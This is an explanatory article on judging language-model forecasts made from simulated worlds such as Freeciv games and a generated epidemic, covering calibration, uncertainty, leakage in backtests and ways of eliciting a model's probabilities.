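# Language-model forecasts from simulated scenarios, and how to judge their calibration

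## What a forecast from a simulated scenario is, and what calibration means

A forecast from a simulated scenario is a prediction about a world that exists only inside a computer program. The forecaster, either a language model or a person, sees the early history of that world and states what will happen next and with how much confidence. Researchers then keep the program running and compare the forecast with what happened.

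In Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, civilizations found cities, research technologies and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a paper on the forecasting benchmark of that name (FBSim), includes a report on a game between five computer-controlled civilizations as it stood at turn 60. One of them, the Komi, has 19 cities and 261 gold, up from 50 gold at turn 1. A model reads the report and must forecast how much gold the Komi will have at turn 90.

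The obvious method is to extend the trend, which can be done in more than one way. The Komi gained 41 gold in the last five turns, and thirty more turns at that pace would bring them to about 507. But their gains have been growing, from 24 gold to 30 to 41, and if the treasury keeps multiplying at its latest rate, it will reach about 730. The Komi may also spend the money, or lose half their cities in a war. A single number would not show how confident the model is in its prediction, so a forecast in FBSim consists of five numbers, spread from low to high. For example, a model might give a 10% chance that the treasury ends below 150 gold, a 50% chance that it ends below 520, and a 90% chance that it ends below 800.

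The vocabulary for such forecasts is small, and the Komi game supplies an example of nearly every term.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A program that holds the state of an invented world and applies rules to move it forward | Freeciv works out, turn by turn, what each civilization builds, earns and loses |
| Random seed | The number from which the program derives its chance events | With one seed the Komi win a battle at turn 75; with another they lose it |
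| Rollout | One run of the simulation forward from a given state | The game saved at turn 60, played on to turn 270 |
| Observation window | The stretch of history that the forecaster may see | Turns 1 to 60 |
| World report | The structured text that presents the observation window | Tables of treasuries and cities, with a list of events |
| Horizon | How far past the end of the window a question looks | A question about turn 90 has a horizon of 30 turns |
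| Held-out outcome | What happened after the window, hidden from the forecaster | The Komi treasury at turn 90 |
| Probability forecast | One number for how likely an event is | "70% that the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240" |
| Quantile forecast | Several values, each with a stated chance that the outcome falls below it | "10% below 150 gold, 50% below 520, 90% below 800" |
| Base rate | How often an event of a given kind occurs across all cases | If 30 of 100 civilizations lose a city between turns 60 and 90, the base rate is 30% |

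### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Suppose the Komi turn out to have 540 gold at turn 90. The model's middle value of 520 was close, so the model was accurate on this question. But we cannot tell from one outcome whether it was appropriately confident.

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened. Calibration is how well stated chances match actual frequencies. Of all the events a forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% should occur, and about one treasury in ten should end up below the value marked as the 10% point. Discrimination is the ability to give higher chances to events that occur than to events that do not. *Forecast verification*, the meteorologists' online guide, calls calibration "reliability" and a forecast that always repeats the base rate "climatology".

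A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about the case at hand. If 30 of 100 civilizations lose a city between turns 60 and 90, a forecaster who answers "30%" for every one of them is calibrated. But a civilization with three hostile neighbours gets the same number as one alone on an island, so the forecasts can't be used to tell which is in more danger. Similarly, on numerical questions, a forecaster could be calibrated without reading the world report by giving the distribution of all civilizations' treasuries at turn 90 as the forecast for each one.

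*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Another gives 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella.

They also describe the opposite failure, where discrimination is perfect but the stated chances are wrong. A forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry day has sorted the days without a mistake, yet it rained on all of the 75% days and none of the 25% days.

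This second fault is much easier to repair. Anyone with the forecaster's record can see that "75%" has meant rain every time and can read it as 100% from then on. The record of the forecaster who always says 50% doesn't help to tell a wet day from a dry one. Foster and Hart also note, from a line of work going back to Foster and Vohra in 1998, that some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run whatever the weather does, without using any knowledge of weather. Good calibration is therefore poor evidence of expertise. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats it as a minimal "sanity check", since a forecaster who fails it is doing something wrong but can pass it and still have little to offer.

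Real forecasts with similar calibration can also differ in how informative they are. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compared a statistical model of Italian football with the betting market's final odds. The two had almost identical calibration errors, but the market did better overall because its probabilities were sharper, meaning more concentrated on one result. A forecast that used only base rates was also close to perfectly calibrated, but it could barely distinguish one match from another.

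Calibration matters in practice, even when two models rank patients almost equally well. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe two models that estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which an earlier study had checked on two million people in the United Kingdom. Given one patient who went on to develop the disease and one who did not, QRISK2-2011 gave the higher risk to the patient who developed it 77.1% of the time, and NICE Framingham did so 77.6% of the time. NICE Framingham therefore had very slightly better discrimination, but it overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A doctor who compared the models only on discrimination would have chosen the one that selects nearly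 twice as many men for treatment.

The better forecaster can also look worse calibrated, particularly when there are few outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred does. Another gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 cardinals about 0.5% each, and one of the five wins. The second forecast is more useful, but it looks worse calibrated because one in five of the "10%" cardinals became pope. Much of this apparent miscalibration comes from having only one conclave. The second forecaster had in effect given even odds that the pope would be one of the five, and a single election cannot show whether those odds were right.

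### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty in the forecaster

A model's forecast that the Komi will have between 150 and 800 gold may be wide for quite different reasons. The outcome may depend on something that has not happened yet. If the Komi win the battle at turn 75 under 60% of seeds and lose it under the rest, the best possible forecast of a win is 60%, and that forecast will look wrong in four rollouts out of ten. Alternatively, the next thirty turns may be fairly settled, and the range may be wide because the model took a figure from the wrong row of the table or predicts the behavior of the game's computer players badly. More careful reading would fix the table error but would not reduce the uncertainty about the battle.

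A saved game makes it possible to measure how much of the doubt is of each kind, which is hard to do for a real event. In *CivWorldBench*, another benchmark that uses Freeciv, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) replayed 92 saved moments from their games eight times each with fresh seeds. Replays from the same state turned out differently, and from that spread they estimate how well a forecaster could do who knew the complete saved state and the game's rules but not the chance events to come. On numerical questions that look 60 to 300 turns ahead, this forecaster would remove about 68% of the error that comes from simply extending the recent trend. No amount of skill would remove the remaining error, roughly a third. The estimate rests on only eight replays per state, so the exact share matters less than its large size.

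The seed of a computer game fixes every dice roll in advance, so nothing in the game is strictly random. Someone with the seed and a copy of the program could calculate exactly how many coins the Komi treasury would hold at turn 90. "Chance" here means whatever a forecaster cannot work out from the state of the world without the seed.

Misreading the report accounts for only a small part of a forecaster's error. Lee and colleagues asked nine models from 2025 for facts stated in the turn-60 reports. Four of the models made no measurable error on the 165 numerical questions, and Gemini 3 Pro had the weakest result, which corresponded to an average error of about 2.4% of the range of values in question. When models like these make wrong forecasts about turn 90, the likelier causes are poor inferences from figures they read correctly and facts missing from the report.

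Missing facts can matter a good deal. Each civilization in Li and colleagues' games has a hidden temperament, such as a taste for aggression or for trade, that shapes what it does. A forecaster can only guess this temperament from the civilization's behaviour. Even a statistical method using 33 measures of behaviour over the previous 80 turns, many more than a forecaster gets, correctly identified which of two civilizations had more of a given trait only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The temperament is a definite number in the program's memory, so the uncertainty comes from what the forecaster doesn't know, but reading the report more carefully would hardly reduce it.

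A well-calibrated forecaster has to allow for all of this uncertainty. If the model above widens its ranges to account for the uncertain outcomes of battles but not for how little it has to go on about the Komi's temperament, the ranges will be too narrow, and too many of the actual treasury values will fall outside them.

### Why forecast an invented world

The question of how much gold the Komi will have is useful only as a test of forecasting, since nobody needs the answer itself. It is asked because the answer is available immediately and real events are awkward to use as tests.

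The best way to test a forecaster is to collect predictions about open questions and wait for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues point out that this can take months or years, so researchers usually run a backtest instead, asking the model to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. But the model has read text written after that date, and *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that it may simply recall the outcome. The choice of question can also reveal the answer. Anyone who learns in 2025 that "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" has a settled answer can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

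Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that a partly remembered outcome moves a forecast part of the way towards the truth. Common scores penalise the square of the error, so halving the distance to the truth removes three quarters of the penalty. A model that vaguely remembers an event can therefore score nearly as well as one that has memorised it.

The standard check for memorisation is to compare a model's scores on events from before and after its training data end, but Zhang and Stadie found that it does not work. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their training data ended, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did markedly better on the earlier of these questions, a pattern that would normally be taken as a sign of memorisation. The explanation that does not involve memorisation is that a model knows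 most about the period just before its training data end, and its knowledge becomes outdated after that.

A new game avoids this difficulty. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a companion study to FBSim, stresses that its games are newly generated and so appear in no public training text. A model may well have read Freeciv's rules and strategy guides, but that is fair background knowledge, like what an economist brings to an inflation forecast. It does not include the events of a particular game, such as what the Komi did at turn 90.

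Another reason to use simulated scenarios is that rare events such as wars, collapses and epidemics are often what people most want to forecast, but history has few examples of them. To test models on real hyperinflation, Merrill and colleagues used 12 episodes from 10 countries. With a simulation, a researcher can keep running the program until it has produced a thousand collapsing civilizations.

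Finally, real history happens only once, so if a forecaster gives a war a 30% chance and it breaks out, nobody can tell from that one event whether 30% was a sensible figure. With a saved game, researchers can restart from the same turn under a hundred different seeds. If war breaks out in 31 of those rollouts, 30% was a good forecast. Lee and colleagues propose scoring forecasts against the frequency across many rollouts instead of a single yes or no.

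Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a researcher can also load an old save of the same game, change exactly one thing and see what difference it makes. Real events don't allow this test, because nobody can observe what would have followed from a different choice. According to Alexander, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about real events. It is much less clear how well they predict what would happen if a government chose differently.

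## From simulated world to forecasting task

FBSim begins with games of Freeciv in which the built-in computer players run all the civilizations, with no human or language model playing. These computer players follow fixed rules, but the games are still not easy to predict. *CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the interface through which FBSim runs Freeciv, and reports that a full game has 87 technologies, 68 types of building, 52 types of unit and six forms of government. Random events can wreck a player's plans, and revolts and conquests can add or remove whole civilizations partway through.

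Lee and colleagues freeze each game at turn 60 and convert its state and history into a world report. They write questions by filling in templates with the names of the civilizations and a future turn, and they get the answers by running the game to turn 270. The forecaster gets the report and a question. The game can be run before the forecaster answers, as long as the report contains no information from after turn 60.

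The questions cover seven horizons, spaced 30 turns apart from turn 90 to turn 270. Numerical questions are about a civilization's gold, territory, population, cities, technologies or overall score. Yes-or-no questions are about comparisons and thresholds, and many have a numerical twin. For example, "How many cities will Komi have at turn 240?" is paired with "Will Komi have more than 25 cities at turn 240?" These pairs make it possible to compare how well a model does on the same subject when it answers with a number and when it answers yes or no.

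| Type of question | Turns asked about | Templates | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no forecast | 90 to 270 | 10 | 4,655 |
| Numerical forecast | 90 to 270 | 6 | 2,310 |
| Yes-or-no reading check | 60 | 10 | 562 |
| Numerical reading check | 60 | 3 | 165 |

All the questions in FBSim come from 11 worlds. Six numerical templates, seven horizons and five civilizations per world make 2,310 numerical questions, but these cover only 55 civilizations. If the Komi lose a big war at turn 80, their cities, territory, population and gold may all be low at every later horizon. The answers therefore provide much less independent evidence than 2,310 unrelated events would.

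Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with real questions. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who treated one winner as certain had about an even chance of beating everyone who gave honest probabilities, so forecasters who gambled and got lucky are concentrated at the top of a ranking. The only remedy with real events is to test over several separate periods, whereas researchers using a simulation can generate more worlds.

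### What the world report contains and leaves out

The Komi game is labeled "seed5" after its random seed. Its report is roughly 300 lines of text, with six maps that show the world at every tenth turn from 10 to 60. The text opens with a list of the five civilizations and a table of where each stands at turn 60. The next tables give the value of each quantity at every fifth turn. For example, the Komi treasury is 50, 55, 65, 76, 91, 102, 113, 132, 151, 166, 190, 220 and 261. Similar tables cover population, technologies, cities, territory, production, military units and more. The text ends with a dated list of events, such as the Komi finishing the Great Wall at turn 56.

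The Komi treasury has risen at every reading, but the rest of the report gives several reasons to expect a fall. The Uyghur treasury had climbed to 179 gold before that civilization fell into anarchy at turn 48, and it was empty by turn 60. The Tongans and the Swiss have lost all their territory, though the Swiss still have 455 gold, more than anyone else, so losing territory does not always empty a treasury. A good forecast of the Komi treasury has to draw on these other histories as well as on the trend.

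The report is a summary that omits much of the saved game. The maps show land and cities but no armies, and the tables count military units without giving their locations, so a reader cannot tell whether the neighbouring Lippians have their troops on the Komi border or at home. Values between the five-turn readings are also missing. However, the forecaster sees the accounts of all five civilizations, whereas a Freeciv player, as Qi and colleagues explain, knows only what its own units and cities have discovered.

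### Checking that the model can read the report

Lee and colleagues use the reading checks, such as a question about how much gold the Komi have at turn 60, to tell a poor forecast from a misread report. These checks do not count towards the forecasting score.

Yes-or-no questions are scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A perfect answer scores 0, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. On the 562 yes-or-no checks, the nine selected models scored between 0.0002 (GPT-5 mini) and 0.0319 (Gemini 3 Pro). If all of Gemini's error came from wrong answers given with full confidence, it would have gotten about 18 of the 562 wrong.

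The same models scored between 0.220 and 0.313 on the forecasts, and those that did best on the reading checks did not forecast best. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second of the nine on the yes-or-no checks but last on the yes-or-no forecasts.

The checks test only whether a model can find a fact when asked for it, which is easier than identifying it as relevant without being prompted. A model could give the Uyghur treasury correctly and still not take the Uyghur collapse into account when it forecasts the Komi treasury. That would count as a forecasting failure in this scheme, probably rightly, but it is close to a reading failure.

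### Forecasts, conditions and interventions

All the questions so far are unconditional, meaning the forecaster reads the report and predicts what will happen. Lee and colleagues distinguish two other kinds, which both contain an "if" and are easy to confuse with each other.

An observational question is about what to expect given that something else turns out to be true. For example, if the Komi have become a republic by turn 90, how many technologies will they have at turn 120? To settle this, researchers would collect many games and look at the civilizations that became republics of their own accord. A civilization must discover The Republic before it can adopt that government, so those that did it early were probably already good at research. The forecaster should therefore treat the fact that the Komi have become a republic as partly evidence of how well they were doing before.

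An interventional question is about what would happen if someone changed the game directly. The researchers copy the saved game at turn 60, switch the Komi government to a republic, and continue playing. Because the researchers imposed the new government, it is not evidence about the Komi's earlier research, and only the effects of the government itself should change the forecast. In the usual notation, where *Y* is the outcome and *X* the condition, the answer to the unconditional question is P(*Y*), to the observational one P(*Y* | *X*), and to the interventional one P(*Y* | do(*X*)).

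FBSim's first release has no observational questions, which need a larger collection of games, but it has two small pilots with interventions. One switches a civilization to a republic, and the other adds 500 gold to its treasury, which would nearly triple the Komi's. Each model forecasts with and without being told of the change, and Lee and colleagues measure how much closer the informed forecast comes to what happened in the edited game.

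A model might change its forecast just because the question mentions a change. Li and colleagues guard against this in their Freeciv benchmark by pairing each real edit with a placebo edit of the same type. For example, when the real edit raises a civilization's aggression by 90 points, the placebo raises it by 3. A forecaster that understands the game should change its forecast a lot after the real edit and hardly at all after the placebo.

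Editing a game can also change its later chance events, because the program draws them all from one sequence of random numbers, taking the next number whenever it needs one. If the richer Komi fight one extra battle, that battle uses up numbers, and every later event gets a different number than it would have had. As Li and colleagues point out, the difference between an edited game and an unedited one therefore reflects both the edit and luck. Researchers can still use a single edited game to score a forecast of that game, but they need many pairs of edited and unedited games to measure the effect of the 500 gold.

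Outside a simulation, nobody can ordinarily score an interventional forecast about a single country or a single war. Suppose an economist says that inflation will fall to 2% if the central bank raises interest rates. If the bank leaves rates alone, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. If it raises them, it does so for its own reasons, perhaps because it expects inflation to climb, so the outcome can only be used to score an observational forecast of inflation given that the bank chose to raise rates. Randomized trials avoid this problem by treating some patients and not others, but they measure average effects over many similar cases, and a national economy has no untreated copy to compare it with. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, met the same obstacle in its FOCUS programme, which aimed to improve analysts' judgments of how history would have gone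 if someone had acted differently. The programme therefore had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

### A simpler world: a generated epidemic

Freeciv has so many moving parts that when a model forecasts badly, it is hard to say which part defeated it. Merrill and colleagues therefore also built a much simpler test from the SIR model, a standard description of an epidemic. It divides a population of size *N* into people who are susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and recovered (*R*), and moves them from group to group each day:

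- new infections = *β* × *S* × *I* / *N*
- recoveries = *γ* × *I*

Here *β* is the transmission rate and *γ* is the share of infected people who recover each day. If *β* = 0.4, *γ* = 0.15 and nearly everyone who isn't infected is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows by about 25% a day. For example, if 1,000 people are infected, about 400 more catch the disease that day and 150 recover, which leaves 1,250 infected.

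At some point a public-health intervention cuts *β* to a fraction of its former value. Merrill and colleagues generated 50 such series, each with its own randomly chosen settings.

| Setting | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Population | 100,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000 |
| People infected at the start | 1 to 9 |
| Day the infection arrives | 10 to 29 |
| Share of infected people who recover each day (*γ*) | 10% to 20% |
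| People whom one early case goes on to infect (*β*/*γ*) | 1.5 to 4 |
| Day of the intervention | 70 to 149 |
| Cut in transmission | 30% to 70% |
| Typical random error in the daily count | 5% to 15% |

A model receives the daily counts of new infections for the first 60 days and forecasts the count 30, 60, 90 and up to 210 days later. The numbers have no label, so the model isn't told that they are infections.

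Trends are hard to extrapolate from this point. In the example above, 25% daily growth would turn 400 new cases a day into about 323,000 a day after 30 days and 261 million a day after 60. No population in the set has more than a million people. The intervention starts after day 60, so the model cannot predict it, but growth has to stop anyway because the epidemic runs out of people to infect. This can happen quite early. With mid-range settings (a population of 500,000, five people infected on day 20, and each early case infecting 2.75 others), the equations give a peak at about day 67, before any intervention has started. A forecaster who recognised the start of an epidemic could therefore expect cases to start falling without knowing anything about public-health policy.

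The epidemic test alone could not show whether accelerating growth or the sudden change caused a model's errors. Merrill and colleagues therefore made a control in which the numbers grow in a straight line, drop suddenly and then resume the same trend. In another version, the drop is permanent. If models forecast the straight-line series well but the epidemics badly, sudden drops alone cannot explain the errors.

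They did not test accelerating growth that continues, and argue that doing so would not help to separate the explanations. But a model that extrapolates strongly scores very badly when growth stops, and this test would have usefully shown how much its score benefits when growth continues.

### Choices that change what the test measures

The end of the observation window determines how difficult the question is and even what it is about. If the epidemic window ran to day 100, many of the series would already be falling, and the model would have to forecast the speed of a decline instead of anticipating one. FBSim always stops at turn 60. Li and colleagues stop their games at various points from turn 60 onwards and show the forecaster three snapshots with a summary of the events in between. When they gave the model they tested only the latest snapshot, without the history, its forecasts got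 worse, so it had been using information from the history that the latest snapshot lacked.

Whoever writes the report also chooses how much detail to keep. A table with values for only every fifth turn can miss a treasury that ran out and recovered in between. In Li and colleagues' records, saves made every ten turns missed brief bankruptcies that saves made every turn caught. Li and colleagues also provide a view of the whole world for some questions and only what one civilization can see for others. Comparing the two shows how much of a model's error is due to missing information. FBSim provides only the wider view. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the report's format can affect the forecasts of both models and people.

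Naming the subject changes the task again. A model given only unlabelled numbers has to work from their shape. If the numbers are labelled as the spread of a disease, it can also use general knowledge about epidemics, including that they end. Merrill and colleagues varied how much their prompts revealed about each series. One prompt added only that "the current trend may or may not continue", another identified the kind of data, and with real data they could also name the place and date. Naming real data is risky because a label such as "Brazil, 1985 to 1989" may lead a model to recall what prices did in Brazil, as well as the general fact that hyperinflations end. Labelling a generated epidemic can add only general knowledge, because no text describes what happened in it.

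A model's score also depends on how well it knows the simulator's rules. FBSim's report is the only information a forecaster receives about the particular world, so what it knows about how Freeciv works comes largely from training. A low score may mean that a model reasons badly about uncertainty, or just that it doesn't know how quickly cities grow in this game. Li and colleagues gave one model study notes about the game, and its forecasts improved. They also print the base rate next to each yes-or-no question, so that a model gains nothing by already knowing how often alliances form in Freeciv.

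General knowledge of a game can also mislead a model. Li and colleagues found that several personality traits in standard Freeciv had little or no effect and that wars were rarely reversed, and they changed the program's code to fix both. A model that knew the standard game well might expect wars in the altered version to last longer than they do. Qi and colleagues see changed rules as an advantage for testing, because a player must then work out how the world behaves instead of relying on public guides. Whether a forecasting test should use familiar or changed rules depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find out how a model would do on inflation or elections, where it has read a great deal about how things work, familiar rules are the closer comparison.

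### Leakage in tests on past events

Backtests on past events need none of this construction and use questions people care about. Their weakness is leakage, where information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the model. In the simplest form, described earlier, the model remembers the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022. Given a 2021 statement by the US central bank, the model doesn't need to infer that inflation is about to rise, because it can recall that it did.

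One precaution is to ask only about events after the model's training data end. Developers publish a cutoff date to tell users when answers may be out of date, but they do not guarantee that the training data contain nothing later. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met President Xi that year. The model did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They do not regard this as proof that later data got in, since newspapers had discussed a possible meeting in October and the model could have guessed the day. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more safely, using only events after the model's release.

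Search engines also leak later information, even when the researcher limits the results to an earlier period. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Nobel Peace Prize winner Nihon Hidankyo, allowing only results from January to September 2024. One page dated January mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Ranking can cause subtler leaks. A search for "jan 6" restricted to the years before 2020 returned articles about American politics, although the date had no special connection with politics until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. The articles may all be correctly dated, but their ranking reflects what became important later.

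Historical data may include later revisions. In 2002, Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer contain the original figures. A model that "forecasts" from the revised figures has information that no investor had at the time. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leaks like this, through the data a model is given, from leaks through its training. Removing the dates from a question does not fully prevent leaks through training, because the model may still recognise the event.

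FutureSearch, a forecasting company, avoids live searches in its BTF-2 benchmark by supplying pages of research with each of 1,417 questions about events from October to December 2025. This prevents live search results from revealing the outcomes, but the training data of a model trained in 2026 may still include accounts of the same events.

Questions can give away their answers, as with the one about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday. Paleka and colleagues examined a published set of questions settled by January 2024, which included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could only have been settled by then if the answer was "yes", so including it gives away the answer. They found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in that set and at least 10% of those in another. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can also be absurdly specific.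 One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which hardly anyone would think to ask unless it had happened.

Using a newly generated game prevents other problems besides the model remembering outcomes. The forecaster can't use a search engine, and nobody revises the turn-60 figures later. Lee and colleagues ask about fixed turns, and either answer is possible at each one. The program also records the outcomes itself, so forecasts aren't marked against wrong answers. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one method that used a search tool to settle questions. There are also no published human forecasts for the model to copy, whereas a model that answers questions from a prediction market may just repeat the market's price.

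Some leakage is still possible. Once researchers publish a set of games, later models may train on them, and the researchers then have to generate new ones. A question about turn 270 also implies that the game lasted that long, which may hint slightly that no civilization had conquered all the others by then. Li and colleagues replaced three of their worlds because the games crashed or ended too early to supply the answers, so their remaining worlds are very slightly biased toward games that kept running.

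A simulated benchmark can still have a narrow range of questions. Paleka and colleagues found that about half of the 6,402 questions in one version of ForecastBench, the real-world benchmark FBSim is named after, came from a single database on armed conflict, and that many followed a handful of templates. FBSim has 16 forecasting templates, all about Freeciv.

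## How the model is asked for a forecast

With the game frozen at turn 60 and the later turns hidden, researchers still have to write the prompt, the text that the model receives. An FBSim prompt starts with the world report, followed by the question and an instruction on the form of the answer. The model must put its numbers between two markers, so that a program can find them among thousands of replies. A prompt in this style for the Komi treasury might read:

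```
WORLD REPORT | Game: seed5 | Snapshot turn: 60
TREASURY (sampled every 5 turns)
Komi: 50, 55, 65, 76, 91, 102, 113, 132, 151, 166, 190, 220, 261
[... about 300 lines on all five civilizations ...]

QUESTION
How much gold will the Komi treasury hold at turn 90?
The answer is the amount the game records at the end of turn 90.
If the Komi no longer exist, the answer is 0.

FORM OF THE ANSWER
Give p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90. The treasury should have a 10%
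chance of ending below p10, a 25% chance of ending below p25,
and so on. Write the five numbers between these two lines:
BEGIN PERCENTILES
END PERCENTILES
```

The two sentences after the question are the resolution rule, which defines in advance what counts as the answer. The word "by" can make this ambiguous. It is clear enough in a sample question from Merrill and colleagues about how many technologies a civilization will have "by turn 90", because technologies in these games never decrease. But "how much gold by turn 90" could mean the amount in the treasury on that turn or the most it had held up to then.

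A model might answer 150, 340, 520, 640 and 800. A yes-or-no question needs only one number, and the prompt can be much shorter. The simplest prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) asks for a probability between 0% and 100% and tells the model to reply "Forecast: X%".

### Six ways to find out how unsure a model is

Quantiles are one of several ways to elicit a model's uncertainty. The table shows how six methods could express the same forecast for the Komi, with 400 gold as the threshold where a method needs one.

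| Method | The Komi forecast | What it assumes | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "67% that the treasury will exceed 400 gold" | The model can put its doubt into a number | It covers one threshold only |
| Stated quantiles | 150, 340, 520, 640, 800 | The model understands what a 10% point is | Ranges are often too narrow, and the extremes are missing |
| Bins | 33% below 400, 57% from 400 to 800, 10% above 800 | Whoever sets the bins knows the plausible range | The edges hint at the answer, and detail within a bin is lost |
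| Sampled continuations | Ten continuations of the treasury series, six or seven of which end above 400 | The spread of the samples matches the model's doubt | The spread depends on the sampling settings |
| Token probabilities | 67% on "Yes" and 33% on "No" as the next word | The chance of a word equals the chance of the event | It needs short, fixed answers and access to the model's internal numbers |
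| Label in words | "Probably more than 400 gold" | Model and reader mean the same thing by "probably" | Nobody can score it without a number |

These six entries agree because they all follow from the same five quantiles. A real model can give quite different answers depending on the method.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares two ways of asking five models yes-or-no questions about 100 prediction-market events. When GPT-5 stated a probability, its Brier score was 0.165. When it answered yes or no ten times and the share of yes answers served as the probability, its score was 0.239, barely better than the 0.25 it would have earned by always saying 50%. The other four models also did worse with the vote. This is expected, because a model that gives an event a 70% probability should say "yes" every time it is asked for its best guess, which makes the vote 100%. Attaching a confidence rating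 to each vote recovered most of the loss.

Asking for a single answer many times can also miss nearly all the variety in a distribution. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests for one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis produced only two airports, while one request for the whole distribution produced 35.

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, rewording the prompt changed the Brier scores of the models' stated probabilities by only about 0.01 or less. Whether the question asked for the chance of "yes" or "no" mattered more for calibration. Asking for each separately, converting the "no" answer to a chance of "yes", and averaging the two improved calibration for four of the five models. The models had apparently leaned towards "yes".

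The ranges a model gives can be far too narrow. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Depending on the model and settings, the ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. They had to be two to five times as wide to reach 95%. The questions were about existing facts, so these figures do not apply directly to forecasts, but they are a good reason not to trust a model's p10 and p90 without checking them.

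Bins avoid the need to explain percentiles. Lee and colleagues used five bins when they asked ten people FBSim questions. Their bins for the treasury spanned 2,000 gold. If each covered 400, the first two would contain 90% of the probability in the Komi forecast above, and the answer would show little of the forecast's shape. A forecaster who sees a bin for 1,600 gold or more also learns that the researchers thought such an amount possible.

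### Sampling from the model

LLMTime, a method that Gruver and colleagues published in 2023, treats forecasting as text completion. The researcher gives the model a row of numbers, lets it write more numbers, and repeats this several times. For the Komi, the model would receive the 13 treasury figures and write six more, and the sixth would be its sample for turn 90. Merrill and colleagues used this method, with ten continuations per series, on versions of Llama 3.1 that had no training in following instructions and could not reliably fill in a form with five quantiles.

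Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the 10% point, which lies somewhere near the lowest sample. Merrill and colleagues also used sampling settings that favour likely tokens (the short pieces of text a model generates one at a time) and exclude the least likely ones, so extreme continuations were rarer than the model's probabilities implied. When the prompt contains only the number series, the model has no information about the Uyghur collapse or the Lippian border.

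*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes a way to get the same information with less computation. A small additional program uses the model's internal state, before the model writes anything, to estimate the quantiles of the samples the model would produce. The program is trained on the model's samples, not on real outcomes, so it reproduces any errors in them.

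A language model's samples may be badly wrong. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked it to produce one flip. The model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. It named the type of distribution and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time for five of six common types, so the cause was not a failure to understand the task. Its samples were still far from the distributions it had named. Larger untrained models did no better.

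Changing the prompt or the sampling settings helped little. Even when Arabi and colleagues used the right answers to choose the best setting for each distribution, they removed only 19% of the error on a test set of unfamiliar distributions. When they asked the model to list several outcomes with their probabilities, those probabilities were as wrong as the samples. A model can therefore identify a distribution correctly but still sample from it inaccurately and list the wrong probabilities.

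Training worked better. Arabi and colleagues rewarded the model for outcomes it produced too rarely and penalised it for those it produced too often. The probability of heads fell to 4.1%, still eight times too high, and the error on types of distribution not included in the training fell by 36%.

These experiments gave the model the correct distribution in the prompt. A forecaster has to work out the distribution first, and even if it does so correctly, its samples could still be badly spread. The experiments do not show that LLMTime fails in the same way, since continuing a series is a different task from simulating flips of a coin described in the prompt. But they mean that researchers need to check the spread of a model's samples against outcomes before treating it as the model's uncertainty.

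### Reading the probabilities of words

Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. If the only permitted answers are "Yes" and "No", researchers can read the two probabilities without sampling.

*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these numbers work as confidence estimates. The models received between 3 and 72 of a person's past reactions to comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, and predicted whether that person would like or dislike the next comment. One model, Ministral 3 8B, was right 53.6% of the time, while a baseline that used only the person's past share of likes was right 59.0% of the time. About 61% of all reactions in the data were likes, so always guessing "like" would probably have beaten both.

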